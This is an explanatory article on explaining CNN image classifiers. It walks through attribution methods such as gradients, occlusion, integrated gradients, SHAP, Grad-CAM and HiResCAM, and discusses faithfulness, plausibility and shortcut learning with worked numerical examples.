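# Explaining convolutional networks: attribution maps, attention, and joint training for the task and its explanation

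## What a CNN computes and what it means to explain a decision

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that turns the pixel values of an image into a score for each of several classes, using numerical weights that it learns from labelled examples. People use CNNs to sort photographs and to look for disease in X-rays. The output is a label and a number, such as "waterbird, 88%", and doesn't show which part of the image the answer depended on. Anyone with access to the network can inspect its weights, but there are usually millions of them, and a single weight means very little by itself.

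*Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) counts any information as an explanation if it helps a user understand, and tell others, why a model decides as it does. For images, this is usually a heatmap laid over the picture. Researchers disagree about whether such heatmaps show what a network uses, whether training a network on explanations can change what it relies on, and whether that training makes it more accurate.

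### One photograph, one small network

A 224 × 224 pixel photograph of a duck on a lake has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so the network receives it as a block of 150,528 numbers. From these, the network must classify the photograph as waterbird or landbird.

The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. A 3-by-3 filter covers nine pixels at a time. At each position the network multiplies the values under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and writes the sum into a new grid. This operation is called convolution. Suppose the picture is grey, the bias is 0, and the filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. On open water, where neighbouring pixels are equally bright, the products cancel and the sum is 0. At the edge of the duck's neck, with a brightness of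 0.1 on the left and 0.9 on the right, the sum is 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4. The new grid, called a feature map, therefore has high values at the positions where the picture goes from dark to light, left to right. Training determines the filters' weights, so nobody has to design them by hand.

Next, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces every negative value with zero. Pooling then shrinks the map: max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, so that a 224-by-224 map becomes a 112-by-112 one. Ras and colleagues write one such layer as

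A^ℓ = maxpool(ReLU(A^(ℓ−1) ∗ K^ℓ + b^ℓ))

where A^(ℓ−1) is the output of the layer below, K^ℓ the filters, b^ℓ the biases and ∗ the convolution. With sixteen filters the first layer produces sixteen feature maps. The filters of the second layer read all sixteen at once, so they can respond to combinations, such as two edges that meet in the shape of a bill. After the second pooling the maps measure 56 by 56, and each cell depends on a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in the photograph. Real networks stack many more layers and their cells depend on much larger patches, but a rough correspondence between places in the map and places in the photograph usually survives. Grad-CAM, a popular way of making heatmaps, relies on it.

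Fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, turn the last feature maps into class scores, also known as logits, as *An Introduction to Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) describes. To convert the scores to probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If the duck gets 3.2 for waterbird and 1.2 for landbird, the probability of waterbird is 0.88. Attribution methods usually explain the logit rather than the probability, as Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) do in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* and Sarpong and Commey (2026) do in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The logit is preferable in practice because the probability of waterbird can rise either when the waterbird score rises or when the landbird score falls, and a map of the probability would mix the two effects.

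A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that can change. The network's software computes it by backpropagation, working backwards from the output through the layers. During training, the slopes are for the weights. The training program measures the error with a loss, which is typically −ln 0.88, or about 0.13, when the correct label has probability 0.88. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. After training, the weights are fixed, and the same procedure can give the slope of the class score with respect to each pixel, ∂f_c/∂x_i. If the slope at a pixel is 0.5, making that pixel brighter by 0.01 raises the waterbird score by about 0.005. One backward pass gives the slope for every pixel (Chaszczewicz 2023, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*), and displaying these slopes as an image makes a simple heatmap.

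### Three places to look for an explanation

The slope image is an example of an attribution map, which gives each pixel or region a score meant to show how much it contributed to one output. It is also a post-hoc explanation, because we compute it from a trained network without changing the network. Some CNNs instead contain an attention mask, a set of weights that the network computes for each image and multiplies into its own feature maps. A weight of 0.9 over the duck's head leaves the head's features almost intact, while a weight of 0.1 over the lake greatly weakens the features there. People interpret the large weights as marking the places that mattered. The third approach is joint training, in which the designer trains the network from the start to give both a right answer and a good explanation. Ras and colleagues call such networks intrinsic methods.

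Unlike a post-hoc map, an attention mask is part of the network's calculation. The network learns to compute the mask during training, usually from the classification loss alone, without being trained to make the mask explain anything. People interpret the mask as an explanation afterwards, assuming that a bigger weight marks a more critical input. Chaszczewicz describes this assumption as abstract and ill-defined.

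In joint training, the designer can give the network an explanation output, which states reasons in a form such as a list of attributes ("webbed feet", "flat bill"), a sentence or a region. The designer can also leave the outputs unchanged and penalise the network's attribution map for departing from a human mask, a region that a person has drawn around the evidence that should matter. This penalty is called an explanation loss. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) gives the usual training loss as the classification loss plus λ times the explanation loss, where λ is a number that the designer picks.

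### Two tasks, one trunk

The version with an additional output is a case of multi-task learning, which means training one network on several targets at once. *ATE-SG* (2023) describes the standard layout as a trunk with branches. The trunk is a block of shared layers that reads the input, and each branch reads the trunk's output and works out its own answer independently of the other branches. In the bird network, the convolutional layers would be the trunk, one branch would produce the two class scores, and the other would predict the attributes. Training minimises

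L = L_task + λ L_second

where L_task penalises wrong classes and L_second penalises wrong attributes. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training.

The two tasks influence each other through the trunk. Training adjusts each branch using only that branch's loss, but it adjusts each trunk weight using the slope of the task loss plus λ times the slope of the other loss (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024, *Unprejudiced Training Auxiliary Tasks Makes Primary Better*). Suppose these slopes are 0.4 and −0.3 for one trunk weight (invented numbers). With λ = 1 the sum is 0.1, so training lowers the weight slightly, which helps classification. With λ = 2 the sum is −0.2, so training raises the weight, which makes classification a little worse on that step.

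The added task's influence depends on the size of its gradients as well as on λ. Li and colleagues note that gradient sizes range from 0.1 to over 100 across tasks, so a task with large gradients can dominate the trunk even when λ is small. There is no settled way to choose λ. In *Enhancing Scientific Named Entity Recognition via Large Language Models* (2026), a study of finding technical terms in text, a very small λ brought almost no gain, and performance on the main task generally fell once λ passed a certain point. Li and colleagues are more concerned about weights that are too low. They argue that added tasks are habitually given low weights and so are learned badly, which limits how much they can help the main task.

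*An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Ruder, 2017) describes several ways a second task can help, most of which go back to Rich Caruana's work in the 1990s. When images are few or noisy, the second set of labels gives additional evidence about which features matter. A feature that is hard to learn from the class label may be easier to learn from another label. For example, the label "webbed feet" identifies the feet as relevant far more directly than "waterbird" does. A trunk shared by two tasks is also less free to overfit to one of them. These are reasons to expect a benefit when the tasks are related, but sharing between unrelated tasks can hurt performance, which Ruder calls negative transfer.

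### The duck and the water behind it

The duck in the photograph sits on a lake, as do most photographed ducks, so a network can often recognize ducks by detecting water. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a rule a shortcut. It works on test images that resemble the training images and fails when conditions change. In one of their examples, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differ between hospitals. Testing on more scans from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since the shortcut works on those too.

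Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water or land. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of the waterbirds in the training images are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard CNN, a ResNet50, on these images. It classified 97.3% of test images correctly when they had the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training images, but its accuracy was only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Researchers still use the dataset to test remedies for background shortcuts, as in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

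Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the network's output depends on (Dembinsky and colleagues, like some others, also call it fidelity). Plausibility is how well the explanation agrees with what people expect. Suppose a network recognises a duck entirely by the water around it. A heatmap that highlights the water is faithful but implausible, because people expect the duck itself to be the reason for the decision. A heatmap that highlights the duck looks right to people, but it is unfaithful because the network's output doesn't depend on the duck.

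The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations owes much to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, in which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized language-processing researchers for conflating the two. A plausible but unfaithful map is the main concern, because it gives nobody a reason to look further. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real grounds. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at explanations, since they would not need one if they already knew how the model worked. Many evaluations ignore this. Comparing an explanation with human judgement, or with labels that humans supply, measures its plausibility.

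A network with two branches can also give a plausible explanation that is not faithful. The attribute branch may correctly detect webbed feet while the class branch, which shares the same trunk, depends on the lake. Jacovi and Goldberg make this point about text generators trained on human-written explanations, where training encourages plausible explanations but does not guarantee faithful ones.

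A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the decision, but not which of their features mattered. Dembinsky and colleagues built test images with three kinds of shortcut: a coloured square in a corner, a background correlated with the class, and a tint over the entire image. Because the tint also covers the object, a network that relied on it could have a perfectly faithful map with much of its weight on the object, and a viewer would probably conclude that the network was working as intended.

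### Scores for maps

Plausibility is the easier of the two to measure, given a human mask. Suppose the duck's mask covers 10,000 pixels, about a fifth of the photograph. The intersection over union (IoU) compares this mask with the pixels of the map that exceed some threshold. It is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If 8,000 pixels exceed the threshold and 6,000 of them lie on the duck, the IoU is 6,000 / (8,000 + 10,000 − 6,000) = 0.5. The result depends on the threshold, so Dembinsky and colleagues compute the IoU at 101 thresholds and take the area under the curve.

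The other common score needs no threshold. It is the share of attribution inside the mask:

share = (sum of |a_i| over pixels inside the mask) / (sum of |a_i| over all pixels)

where a_i is the attribution of pixel i. Dembinsky and colleagues call it Importance Mass; Arras and colleagues, whose maps contain only positive values, call it relevance mass accuracy. The two scores can come apart badly. A map that puts everything on 500 pixels of the bill has a share of 1.0, and an IoU of at most 500 / 10,000 = 0.05. Arras and colleagues object to IoU for this reason, as a classifier may well need only part of an object. The share has its own trap: a map that spreads its values evenly over the whole photograph still gets 0.2, simply because the duck fills a fifth of it.

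A related score, relevance rank accuracy, selects the highest-ranked pixels, as many as there are in the mask, and reports the fraction that fall inside it. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses this score and defines explanation quality as agreement with a region marked by an expert, which makes it a measure of plausibility. If a network relies on the lake, all these scores reward the wrong map. The background of an ordinary photograph can carry information, so Arras and colleagues avoid this problem with computer-generated scenes whose plain background carries none. Whatever the network uses in these scenes must be on the objects.

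Testing a map's faithfulness requires changing the image and measuring how the output changes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the two tests that have become standard. The deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the output depends most on the pixels with the highest attribution, the probability drops early and the area under the probability curve is small. The following invented numbers describe the lake-dependent network and its two maps, with a fifth of the pixels removed at each of five steps.

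| Pixels removed | Probability of "waterbird", lake map | Probability of "waterbird", duck map |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 40% | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each step is a strip 0.2 wide, and its height is the average of the probabilities at its two ends. For the lake map, the area is 0.2 × (0.74 + 0.56 + 0.51 + 0.50 + 0.50) = 0.56. For the duck map, it is 0.2 × (0.87 + 0.84 + 0.76 + 0.625 + 0.525) = 0.72. The lake map has the better score because its area is lower, although its overlap with a mask of the duck would be close to zero. This two-class network gives a probability of 0.50 for a blank picture, so no map could have an area far below 0.50. The areas are useful for comparing maps of the same network on the same images, preferably alongside a random ordering of the pixels, but mean little alone.

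The insertion test instead starts from an image without the evidence and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. A large area under the score curve is good. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) gives the usual interpretation that a high insertion score together with a low deletion score means the explanation is faithful to the predictor.

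"Removing" a pixel means replacing it with another value, and the choice of value affects the result. Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion they start with a heavily blurred copy of the image, because the classifier might mistake an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas for a balloon. Both methods make the network classify images unlike those it was trained on, which is the main criticism of these tests. The tests are also only proxies for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so each test of faithfulness rests on its own assumptions, and results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore ask how faithful a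 method is, and for which models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

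## Computing an attribution map after training

The least intrusive way to explain the duck network's decision is to compute an attribution map from the network without changing it. Most of the methods in use date from 2013 to 2017. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches two of them, the input gradient and Grad-CAM.

### The case for leaving the network alone

Computing a map doesn't change the network's weights, so it can't make the network less accurate. It also requires no labels beyond the class labels, so nobody has to draw masks around ducks or list their attributes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) point this out for their gradient maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) argue in *Grad-CAM* that their method avoids the usual trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, because it works on existing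 networks without retraining them or changing their architecture.

In *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) give an example where training for the explanation reduced accuracy. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, their ordinary ResNet34 classified 79.1% of test images correctly. ProtoPNet, which learns typical image parts during training and classifies new images by their similarity to those parts, reached 66.4%. When Boubekki and Clemmensen instead froze the ordinary network and replaced its final layer with one that finds the nearest typical example of a class, accuracy was 78.6%. Replacing part of a trained network can still reduce accuracy much more, as it fell to 52.8% in a version that based its predictions on features from three depths of the network. An attribution map avoids this problem because it replaces no part of the prediction. Boubekki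 and Clemmensen add that networks with built-in explanations differ from the ordinary networks people want to understand, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

Post-hoc methods also work on networks that somebody else trained. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, applied their method, integrated gradients, to a published network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions even though they had different neighbours. This led them to a flaw in the architecture, which made all atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contribute identically.

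Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find a different kind of fault, a gender bias in the training data. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on held-out pictures from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network misclassified several female doctors and male nurses. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses but kept the number of images per class the same. The retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

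A model with such faults can still have high held-out accuracy. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% held-out accuracy. Explanations of its predictions showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers, so a person who saw those words highlighted would know at once that something was wrong. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

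An auditor needs the network's weights to use gradient methods. Occlusion, LIME and one version of SHAP only require submitting images and reading the scores, so an auditor could use them on a network that a company offers as a web service.

### The slope of the score at each pixel

If a class score were just a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each weight would tell us how important its pixel is. A CNN's score isn't a weighted sum, but for images very close to a particular photograph x₀ it behaves almost like one, with the gradient supplying the weights:

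S_c(x) ≈ wᵀx + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂x at x₀

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, and it is the justification that Simonyan and colleagues give for the input gradient. To make the map, they compute w and keep the largest absolute slope among each pixel's three colour values:

M_ij = max over k of |w_ijk|

where k runs over red, green and blue. The absolute value discards the sign. A bright spot in the map may therefore be a pixel that lowers the waterbird score when it gets brighter.

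The maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest with a network trained only on class labels, and used the maps to draw boxes around objects. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose system was trained on object locations.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* notes that such maps tend to be noisy. A deeper problem arises where the score levels off, and Sundararajan and colleagues show it with a network that has a single input:

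f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient gives x no importance, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Similarly, when a network has more than enough evidence from the duck's bill, the slope of its output with respect to the bill's pixels may be almost 0.

### Covering part of the image

Occlusion avoids this problem by making a large change instead of a tiny one. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slide a grey square across the image and record the network's output at each position. The attribution of a position p is the drop it causes:

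a(p) = f_c(x) − f_c(x with a grey square at p)

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains that the drops together form a heatmap. A square 32 pixels wide that moves 16 pixels at a time has 13 × 13 = 169 positions on a 224-by-224 photograph, and each position requires a separate run of the network.

In Zeiler and Fergus's test image of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" drops sharply when the square covers the dog's face, and if the ball remains visible, the network predicts "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active feature map responds to the text on the car, but the classifier is most sensitive to the wheel. So a strong response inside the network doesn't by itself show that the class score depends on it.

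The results vary with the size of the square and what fills it. Some researchers use random pixels instead of grey. Occlusion can also miss evidence that appears twice in the image. If either of the duck's feet is enough for the network to recognise a waterbird, covering either one alone changes nothing, so both feet get a score of zero.

### Adding up the slopes from a blank image

Integrated gradients combines slopes with a comparison to a baseline, an image x′ that stands for the absence of evidence. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image. The attribution of pixel i is

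IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the photograph). In practice, the program makes a series of images that fade from black to the photograph, computes the gradient for each, averages the gradients, and multiplies each pixel's average by its difference from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 images are usually enough.

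For the network that levels off, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second half. The average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is exactly how much the output rose. This holds in general, and the property has the name completeness:

Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

If the duck photograph gets a probability of 0.88 and the black image gets 0.50, the attributions of all the pixels sum to 0.38. Completeness also provides a way to check the computation. If the computed attributions don't add up to roughly the right total, the program needs more steps.

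Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method by setting out properties it should have, which they call axioms, because they didn't trust the available tests. If altering an image produces a strange score, the cause may be the unnatural image, a flaw in the network or a flaw in the attribution method, and they found no test that could separate the three. One axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the input differs from the baseline in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient fails this at x = 2. Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if their internals differ. Integrated gradients satisfies both axioms.

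The axioms don't determine which baseline to use. With a black baseline, x_i − x′_i is zero for every black pixel, so the black feathers of a duck get no attribution even if the network depends on them. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and conveys no signal, and acknowledge that an image of random noise would also qualify. No baseline gives the two-class bird network a probability near zero for both classes, because the two probabilities add up to 1.

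### LIME, SHAP and relevance propagation

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Ribeiro and colleagues, approximates the network near one image with a much simpler model. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels (superpixels), greys out random selections of them, and records the network's output for each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum to these outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The weights of the most important patches become the explanation. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues note that no selection of patches can explain why a network labels sepia photographs "retro", and that if the network's behaviour is far from linear even near the image, there may be no faithful weighted sum.

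SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and define the share of feature i as

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where M is the number of features, S runs over all sets of features without i, and f(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. This is the average change in the output when i joins, over every order in which the features could arrive. Lundberg and Lee prove that it is the only additive attribution with three properties. The shares and a base value add up to the output, missing features get nothing, and a feature's share never falls when a change to the model raises or preserves its contribution in every context. With 20 image regions there are already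 about a million sets, so programs approximate. Kernel SHAP does so with LIME's regression, but with weights for the altered copies that recover the Shapley values.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the class score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed. If a neuron has relevance 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) explains that the total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what the biases absorb. Different versions of the rule treat negative contributions differently. Lundberg and Lee put the method in the same additive family as LIME and SHAP. Sundararajan and colleagues object that it breaks implementation invariance, since two networks with identical outputs can get different maps.

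### Heatmaps from the last feature maps

Class activation mapping (CAM) works with the last feature maps instead of the pixels. The feature maps are coarse, typically 14 by 14 cells, but they respond to larger structures like heads and wheels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, use networks that end in global average pooling, which reduces each feature map A^k to its average, followed by one layer that multiplies each average by a class weight w_k^c and adds up the results. Since both steps are linear, the network would get the same score by weighting the maps first and averaging afterwards. The weighted maps, before averaging, are the explanation:

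M^c_ij = Σ_k w_k^c A^k_ij

Ignoring the bias, the cells of this map sum to the class score, up to a constant factor. The program enlarges the map to the size of the photograph for display.

Many networks of the time didn't end this way, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove the fully connected layers and retrain the networks, which weakens the practical case for post-hoc explanation. The share of images whose top answer was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers to AlexNet lowered its error to 44.9%.

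Grad-CAM removes the need for retraining by using gradients where CAM uses the weights of the last layer. It first computes the gradient of the class score y^c with respect to every cell of every feature map, and averages it over the cells of each map:

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij

where Z is the number of cells in a map. It then adds up the feature maps with these averages as weights and sets negative values to zero:

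L^c = ReLU( Σ_k α_k^c A^k )

Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU to show only evidence for the class. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than that class.

Grad-CAM can produce very different maps for different classes, unlike some gradient methods. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, its map for "cat" covers the cat and its map for "dog" covers the dog. Guided Backpropagation, which modifies the input gradient and shows sharp detail, gives nearly the same map for both. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the two kinds of map to make one that is both detailed and class-specific. They showed people maps from photographs with two kinds of object and asked which kind each map depicted. People were right 61.2% of the time with the combined maps and 44.4% of the time with Guided Backpropagation alone.

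### What averaging the gradient can erase

Averaging the gradients loses no information in a network with global average pooling, because every cell of a feature map has the same gradient. If the last feature map goes directly into a fully connected layer, each cell has its own weight, so the gradients can differ. For example, take a network with one 2 by 2 feature map, A = [[3, 0], [0, 1]], a bias of 0, and score gradient [[1, 0], [0, −1]]. The score is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2, but the average gradient is (1 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0, so Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by zero.

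| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM (activation × average gradient) | Activation × own gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | | | 0 | 2 |

The Grad-CAM map is blank, although the score depends entirely on this feature map. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives [[3, 0], [0, −1]], whose entries sum to the score. The top left cell raises the score by 3, and the bottom right cell lowers it by 1.

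This cell-by-cell product is the method that Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose:

HiResCAM^c = Σ_k (∂y^c/∂A^k) ⊙ A^k

where ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell. A blank map is an extreme case, and their own complaint is that Grad-CAM highlights places the network didn't use. A small change to the example shows how. If the bottom right gradient is −0.5 instead of −1, the average is 0.125 and the Grad-CAM map is [[0.375, 0], [0, 0.125]]. The bottom right cell now appears as evidence for the class, when it actually lowers the score by 0.5. Within one feature map, Grad-CAM can only copy the pattern of the activations or invert it as a whole, so it can't show that one cell helped and another hurt.

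For networks that end in a single fully connected layer, Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM, computed at the last convolutional layer, shows exactly what each cell of the feature map contributed to the score. This follows because the network gets the score by adding up the same products that appear in the map. The guarantee covers only these cells, not individual pixels, and it does not extend to networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG. Standard ResNets, GoogLeNets and DenseNets use global average pooling, and for them CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map.

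To compare the two methods on photographs, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling. They measured how far each map was from the true contributions of the cells. The distance was zero for HiResCAM, as the proof requires, and between 0.63 and 3.03 for Grad-CAM, depending on the class and the network. Although Grad-CAM's maps were less faithful, they were more plausible. Online workers who compared 250 pairs of maps judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. For birds, 61% of the answers favoured Grad-CAM on focus and 26% favoured HiResCAM. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with outlines of the objects, with an average IoU of 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet. Grad-CAM's errors could be more serious in chest scans, where it sometimes highlighted the heart or the body wall as the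 basis for detecting lung problems, when HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

### Why two sound methods can disagree

Grad-CAM's blank map is a mistake, but two maps can also differ when neither is mistaken. Suppose a network gets evidence x₁ from the duck's bill and x₂ from the water, and its waterbird score is their sum until it levels off at 1.5:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1.5 − ReLU(1.5 − x₁ − x₂)

For a photograph with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the score is 1.5. Three of the methods above give three different attributions when zero is both the baseline and the replacement value.

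| Method | Bill | Water | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 | 0 | Change in the score per unit of a tiny change in this evidence |
| Occlusion | 0.5 | 0.5 | Drop in the score if this evidence disappears |
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.75 | Share of the rise from the baseline |

The gradient is zero because the score has levelled off. Occluding the water leaves x₁ = 1 and lowers the score by 0.5, to 1. Along the path from the baseline, the score rises for the first three quarters and then stays constant, so integrated gradients assigns 0.75 to each input, for a total of 1.5. All three results are correct. Occlusion shows how the score would change if the duck were on land, while integrated gradients divides the entire score between the inputs.

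Two methods that divide up the entire score can still divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the whole path and a change in x₂ would make no difference. The Shapley rule gives each input half the credit, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have moved from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

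Attribution methods often disagree. Selvaraju and colleagues compared several kinds of map with occlusion on 2,510 photographs. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. They count this in Grad-CAM's favour because CAM (0.208) and Guided Backpropagation (0.168) scored lower, but the agreement is still weak. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

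Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see: what counts as a missing feature, which baseline to compare with, which path to follow from that baseline, which altered images to try, and what total to preserve while passing relevance backwards. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report theirs along with the heatmap. These choices don't explain every failure, however. Guided Backpropagation can produce a convincing map even when the network's weights have been randomised.

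### Searching for the regions that matter together

Most of these methods give each pixel or region its own number. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, look for a set of regions that supports the prediction as a group, and they claim better faithfulness than earlier methods. They also avoid gradients, on the grounds that gradients don't directly measure how image regions affect the output. Their method TRACE divides the image into about 64 regions and looks for the k regions that give the highest value of

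F(S) = f_y(x_S)

where x_S is the image with only the regions in S visible and a baseline everywhere else, and f_y is the probability of the class. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 regions from 64, so TRACE can't try them all. It draws a batch of random selections, runs the network on each, keeps the best ones, and makes the regions in them more likely to appear in the next batch. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the best selection it has found, which isn't necessarily the best one possible.

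Earlier search methods were greedy. At each step, they added the region that raised the score the most. A greedy search can miss two regions that raise the score only when added together, such as two halves of a bill. Ranking 64 regions this way also takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs of the network. When users want a full ranking, Gu and colleagues start from TRACE's selection and rank the remaining regions with a greedy search. Their second method, CoPAIR, finds a starting point by first testing larger groups of regions, singly and in pairs.

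Gu and colleagues report that TRACE achieves the best results so far on insertion and deletion tests among methods that only run the network forwards, including on an ordinary ResNet-101. However, these tests favour TRACE, because the insertion test records the class probability as regions appear, which is almost exactly what TRACE maximises. A search over many partly blank images could also find selections that score well only because the network responds oddly to such images, and a high insertion score would not reveal this.

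## Reading the network's attention as its explanation

An attribution map is calculated separately from the network's output, so somebody has to check that it matches how the network produced that output. An attention mask seems to need no such check, because the network uses the mask to calculate its output.

Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer (2022), in *Bounded logit attention*, argue for built-in explanations because the faithfulness of a post-hoc map is always open to question, whereas a trained explanation module gives accurate insight "by construction". The mask is also ready as soon as the network has classified the image, while Grad-CAM needs a backward pass and occlusion needs many extra runs. Attention can also make a network more accurate, which no post-hoc map can do. *Learn To Pay Attention* (2018) reports a 7% gain from adding trainable attention to a VGG network on CIFAR-100,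 a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

### How CBAM weights channels and places

Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, describe a popular design, the Convolutional Block Attention Module, which fits into almost any CNN. At some layer, the duck photograph has become a stack F of feature maps, or channels. CBAM multiplies the stack by two masks, one after the other:

F′ = M_c(F) ⊗ F

F″ = M_s(F′) ⊗ F′

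The channel mask M_c has one weight per feature map. The module reduces each map to its average and its maximum, passes both lists of numbers through the same small two-layer network (MLP), and adds the results:

M_c(F) = σ( MLP(AvgPool(F)) + MLP(MaxPool(F)) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If one map responds to bills, a high weight preserves that response wherever it occurs in the photograph.

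The spatial mask M_s has one weight per position, so people can display it as a heatmap. At each position, the module takes the average and the maximum over all channels. This gives two grids, and a 7-by-7 filter f reads both at once:

M_s(F′) = σ( f^(7×7)( [AvgPool(F′); MaxPool(F′)] ) )

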